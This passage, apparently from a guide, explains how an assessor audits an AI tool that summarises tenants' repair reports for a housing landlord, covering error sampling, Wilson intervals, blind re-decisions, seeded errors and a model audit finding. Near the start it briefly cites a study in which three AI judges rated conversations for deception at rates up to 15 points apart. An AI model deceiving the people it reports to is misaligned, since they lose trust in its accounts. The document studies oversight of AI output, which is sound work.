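The assessors mark separately before discussing their differences. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers likewise examined each of 400 random items without seeing one another's answers. A model could do the marking faster, but the choice of model might change the result. In *ASSERT* (2026), three models judged the same 120 conversations for deception, and their reported rates differed by up to 15 percentage points.

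The surveyors find serious errors in 12 of the 300 summaries. Nine are omissions, and the other three are fabrications or overstatements.

12 ÷ 300 = 4%

Another 300 reports would have given a slightly different figure, so the assessor needs a range. The simplest textbook formula gives 1.8% to 6.2%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that this formula usually gives too narrow a range for small samples. If the sample contains no errors, the range shrinks to zero, as though the assessor had proved the tool perfect. They recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for yes-or-no results. If *p* is the share of errors, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is:

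[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 12 errors in 300 summaries, this gives an error rate of about 2.3% to 6.9%. Across the year's 12,000 summaries, the best estimate is 480 serious errors, with a plausible range of about 280 to 820.

If the surveyors had found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would have been about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. A tool with a true error rate of 1% would produce an error-free sample of 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Even an error-free sample would therefore have been consistent with up to 120 serious errors a year.

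The formula treats the reports as independent. If five of the 12 errors came from one tower block where a caretaker reports everything on the same confusing form, the sample would contain less information than its size suggests. Bowyer and colleagues found that ignoring such clusters also makes the range too narrow.

### A targeted sample for rare, grave errors

A random sample often misses rare errors. If six of the 12,000 summaries contained a grave error, a random sample of 300 would have an 86% chance of including none of them, and the assessor might wrongly conclude that the summaries contained no grave errors.

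According to the GAO, a targeted selection can work when auditors know which risk factors to look for. The assessor searches the tenants' reports for words such as "fumes", "oxygen" and "newborn", rather than the summaries, because a summary that leaves out a detail also leaves out the word being searched for. The search terms also include symptoms, since a tenant may complain of headaches without mentioning carbon monoxide.

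The search finds 150 reports, and the surveyors read them all. Four of the summaries contain a grave error, and officers caught three of these. In the fourth case, the tenant had written that everyone got headaches when the boiler was on. The summary read "Boiler noisy, service requested", the officer gave it the low rating, and the software booked a visit for 19 days later. The tenant rang again on the third day, and an engineer found a leaking flue.

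Those four errors can't be added to the 12 from the random sample. The assessor chose the 150 reports because they were dangerous, so their error rate can't be used to estimate the rate among ordinary ones. Landlords already combine broad and targeted checks in other work. Manningham Housing Association's *DAMP, MOULD AND CONDENSATION* (2026) summarises a draft process in which staff inspect 20% of ordinary repairs afterwards, but every job connected with a complaint or a disrepair claim.

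### Blind re-decision

A faulty summary does no harm if the officer would have given the same rating anyway. Asking officers whether a summary influenced them won't establish whether they would have. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people judge four products from Amazon's AI summaries and from customers' reviews. Whichever source people saw first anchored their opinion, and they often underestimated the summaries' influence. Judging products such as bin bags is very different from rating a hazard, but Larkmoor's officers also see the summary first.

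In a blind re-decision, Officer B, who has never handled the case, reads the tenant's full report and chooses a rating without seeing the summary or the original decision. The assessor uses the random sample of 300 closed cases, so no tenant's repair depends on the result.

Some disagreement is normal even when both officers have the same information. *(De)Noise* (2024) is about this kind of inconsistency and proposes decision aids to reduce it. The assessor needs to measure this disagreement as a control, so Officer C also rates every report from the full text, without seeing B's answer.

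| Comparison | Different ratings |
|---|---|
| Original officer (with summary) and Officer B (full report only) | 39 of 300 (13%) |
| Officer B and Officer C (both full report only) | 33 of 300 (11%) |

Without the control, the assessor might have reported that the summaries changed 13% of decisions, or 1,560 a year. With the control, the difference is two percentage points, or 240 decisions a year, which could easily be due to chance. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) reported a similar result with AI judges. In one set-up, most of the change in outcomes when one judge replaced another came from each judge's own inconsistency, and the replacement itself added only about three points.

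The assessor learns more by reading the 39 cases. Edit histories and case notes show that the original officers had corrected six of the 12 serious errors before choosing a rating. Of the other six, five are among the 39, and in each of those Officer B's reason mentions information that the summary had left out or changed. In the sixth case, B also chose the low rating after reading the full report, so the error may not have affected the rating.

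The original officers were working through a live queue, while B and C knew they were taking part in a test and had no calls to answer, so some of the difference could come from haste rather than the summary. The assessor could check by having another officer rate the closed cases with the summary under the same test conditions. At five minutes a report, this would add about 25 hours to the 50 or so that the other two sets of ratings take.

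### How many serious errors pass review

Over nine weeks, the assessor puts 40 seeded errors into the live queue, and officers catch 22 of them. That is a catch rate of 55%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 40% to 69%, so they miss 45%. The number of serious errors that pass review each year is then:

12,000 × 0.04 × 0.45 = 216

Both measured rates are uncertain. Taking the best or worst end of each range gives a total between about 85 and 495, but both rates are unlikely to be at their extremes together. If the two uncertainties are independent, a more realistic range is roughly 110 to 410.

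The estimate assumes above all that officers catch natural errors as often as seeded ones. A hospital experiment gives a reason to doubt this. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms showing cancer into radiologists' ordinary work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, but only 12% of the same cancers in a later test session where half the cases showed cancer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) also found that people labelling data missed fewer targets when targets were more common.

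Larkmoor's assessor kept the seeding rate to about 2%, but this still raised the share of summaries with serious errors from about 4% to 6%. Finding one error may also make an officer more alert. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising AI agents fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when they had just seen an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These samples are small, and the second group's low result may be due to chance.

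The random sample provides a direct check on the assumption. Officers had corrected six of its 12 natural errors, or 50%. That is close to the 55% for seeded errors, but with only 12 errors the true rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The six uncorrected errors also give an estimate that doesn't depend on seeding. It is 240 uncorrected errors a year (6 ÷ 300 × 12,000), with a range of about 110 to 515. Seeding was still useful because it shows which kinds of error officers miss. They caught 14 of the 20 seeded fabrications and overstatements, but only 8 of the 20 omissions.

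The assessor can recalculate the estimate to see how much each assumption matters.

| Assumption changed | Serious errors passing review each year |
|---|---|
| None | 216 |
| Three-quarters of natural errors are omissions, as in the random sample | 252 |
| Officers' catch rate on natural errors is lower by the same proportion as the radiologists' (44%, not 55%) | 269 |
| The surveyors missed one serious error in four | 288 |

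All of these changes push the figure up, so 216 is more likely to be too low than too high. The estimate applies only while the model, the prompt and the mix of reports stay roughly the same. A cold winter or a new model version would call for a fresh sample.

### Setting the rating

A 1.8% chance that a serious error passes review (216 ÷ 12,000) could be very good or very bad, depending on what the errors do. The assessor can start with the break-even rule in *Counting the Bandages*, which divides the time a check takes by the time lost to a missed error.

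Reading a full report takes five minutes. Larkmoor's managers estimate that a serious error takes up an average of 20 hours (1,200 minutes) in extra repairs, complaints and tenants' lost time. The break-even error rate is therefore 5 ÷ 1,200, or about 0.4%, which comes to 50 errors a year. This threshold is probably too high, because the 20 hours don't include anyone's illness or injury.

| Rating | Serious errors passing review | Grave errors |
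|---|---|---|
| Adequate | The whole range is below 0.4% | None found past review |
| Minor weakness | The estimate is below 0.4%, but the top of the range isn't | None found past review |
| Significant weakness | The estimate is from 0.4% to 4% | None found past review |
| Serious weakness | The estimate is above 4%, ten times break-even | Or at least one passed review |

These thresholds are a judgement, and Larkmoor's board should see them before the results. They would be different for another decision. If an error led only to a wasted one-hour trip, the break-even rate would be 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%.

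The scale also shows when a sample is too small. If the surveyors had found no errors that had got past review in 300 reports, the true rate could still have been as high as 1%, so Larkmoor couldn't have earned "adequate". Bringing that upper limit down to 0.4% would have required about 750 reports with no such errors (3 ÷ 750).

Larkmoor's estimate of 1.8% points to a significant weakness, but the leaking flue makes it a serious one. The tenant's second call prevented an injury, and nothing in Larkmoor's process would have. The head of repairs might still object that one case in 12,000, in which nobody was hurt, shouldn't decide the rating, but the targeted search covered only 150 reports, so there could be others. The assessor should describe the case in the finding so that readers can judge for themselves, but shouldn't use it to estimate how many such cases occur each year.

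### Writing the finding

Some action can't wait for the final report. With 8,400 low-urgency jobs a year and a four-week wait, about 650 are open at any time. The assessor asks Larkmoor to have someone read the tenants' reports for those jobs immediately, which takes about 54 hours.

The GAO describes four elements of an audit finding: the criteria (what should happen), the condition (what does happen), the cause and the effect. The example finding below includes the criteria and the cause in the condition, and adds the evidence and a remedy.

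> **Officers rate hazards from AI summaries that leave out dangers**
>
> **Rating:** serious weakness
>
> **Condition:** Officers should consider each tenant's health and circumstances when they rate a repair. In practice they often rely on an AI summary, because the case screen opens on it and hides the tenant's report behind a link. Software then books low-urgency jobs without another check.
>
> **Evidence:** In a random sample of 300 of the year's 12,000 reports, 12 summaries (4%; 95% interval 2.3% to 6.9%) had an error serious enough to put a hazard in too low a category. Officers had corrected six of them. In a separate test they caught 22 of 40 seeded errors (55%; 40% to 69%), including only 8 of 20 omissions. In a targeted search of 150 high-risk reports, one summary left out signs of carbon monoxide, and the software booked a visit for 19 days later.
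>
> **Consequence:** About 216 serious errors a year probably pass review, with a plausible range of 110 to 410. This assumes that officers catch natural errors as often as seeded ones. Not every error leads to a wrong rating or to harm, but some could leave tenants in danger for weeks.
>
> **Remedy:** The head of repairs should:
> - stop automatic bookings today for any report that mentions fumes, breathing problems, pregnancy or a young child
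> - change the screen within one month, so that officers read the report and note a provisional rating before they see the summary
> - add household health and signs of immediate danger to the prompt within one month, and test the new version before use
> - commission a repeat of all the tests within six months

Reading every report would take up to 1,000 hours a year, a little over half of one full-time job. By the managers' own estimate, 216 missed errors take up 4,320 hours, so the change would save more time than it took even if it prevented only a quarter of them.

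Larkmoor might prefer to buy a second AI tool that flags doubtful summaries, and have officers read only the reports behind them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar choice for food stamp payments in the US. Even when the AI found every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to their target. Combining flags with ordinary review brought 27 to their target, because people also found errors in cases the AI hadn't flagged. A flagging tool could help at Larkmoor, but only as an addition to reading the reports.

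Permanent seeding would probably be a weak remedy as well. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening was no better at finding cancers than having two people read each scan. Training may work better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes laboratory tests of several ways to help people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also led to more false alarms. For Larkmoor, more false alarms would mean more wasted trips, which are much easier to put right than a missed leak.

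The repeat tests need a new random sample and new seeded errors, because officers will have seen the old ones. They should also include another targeted search, since better results on ordinary reports wouldn't show that officers would catch another leaking flue.
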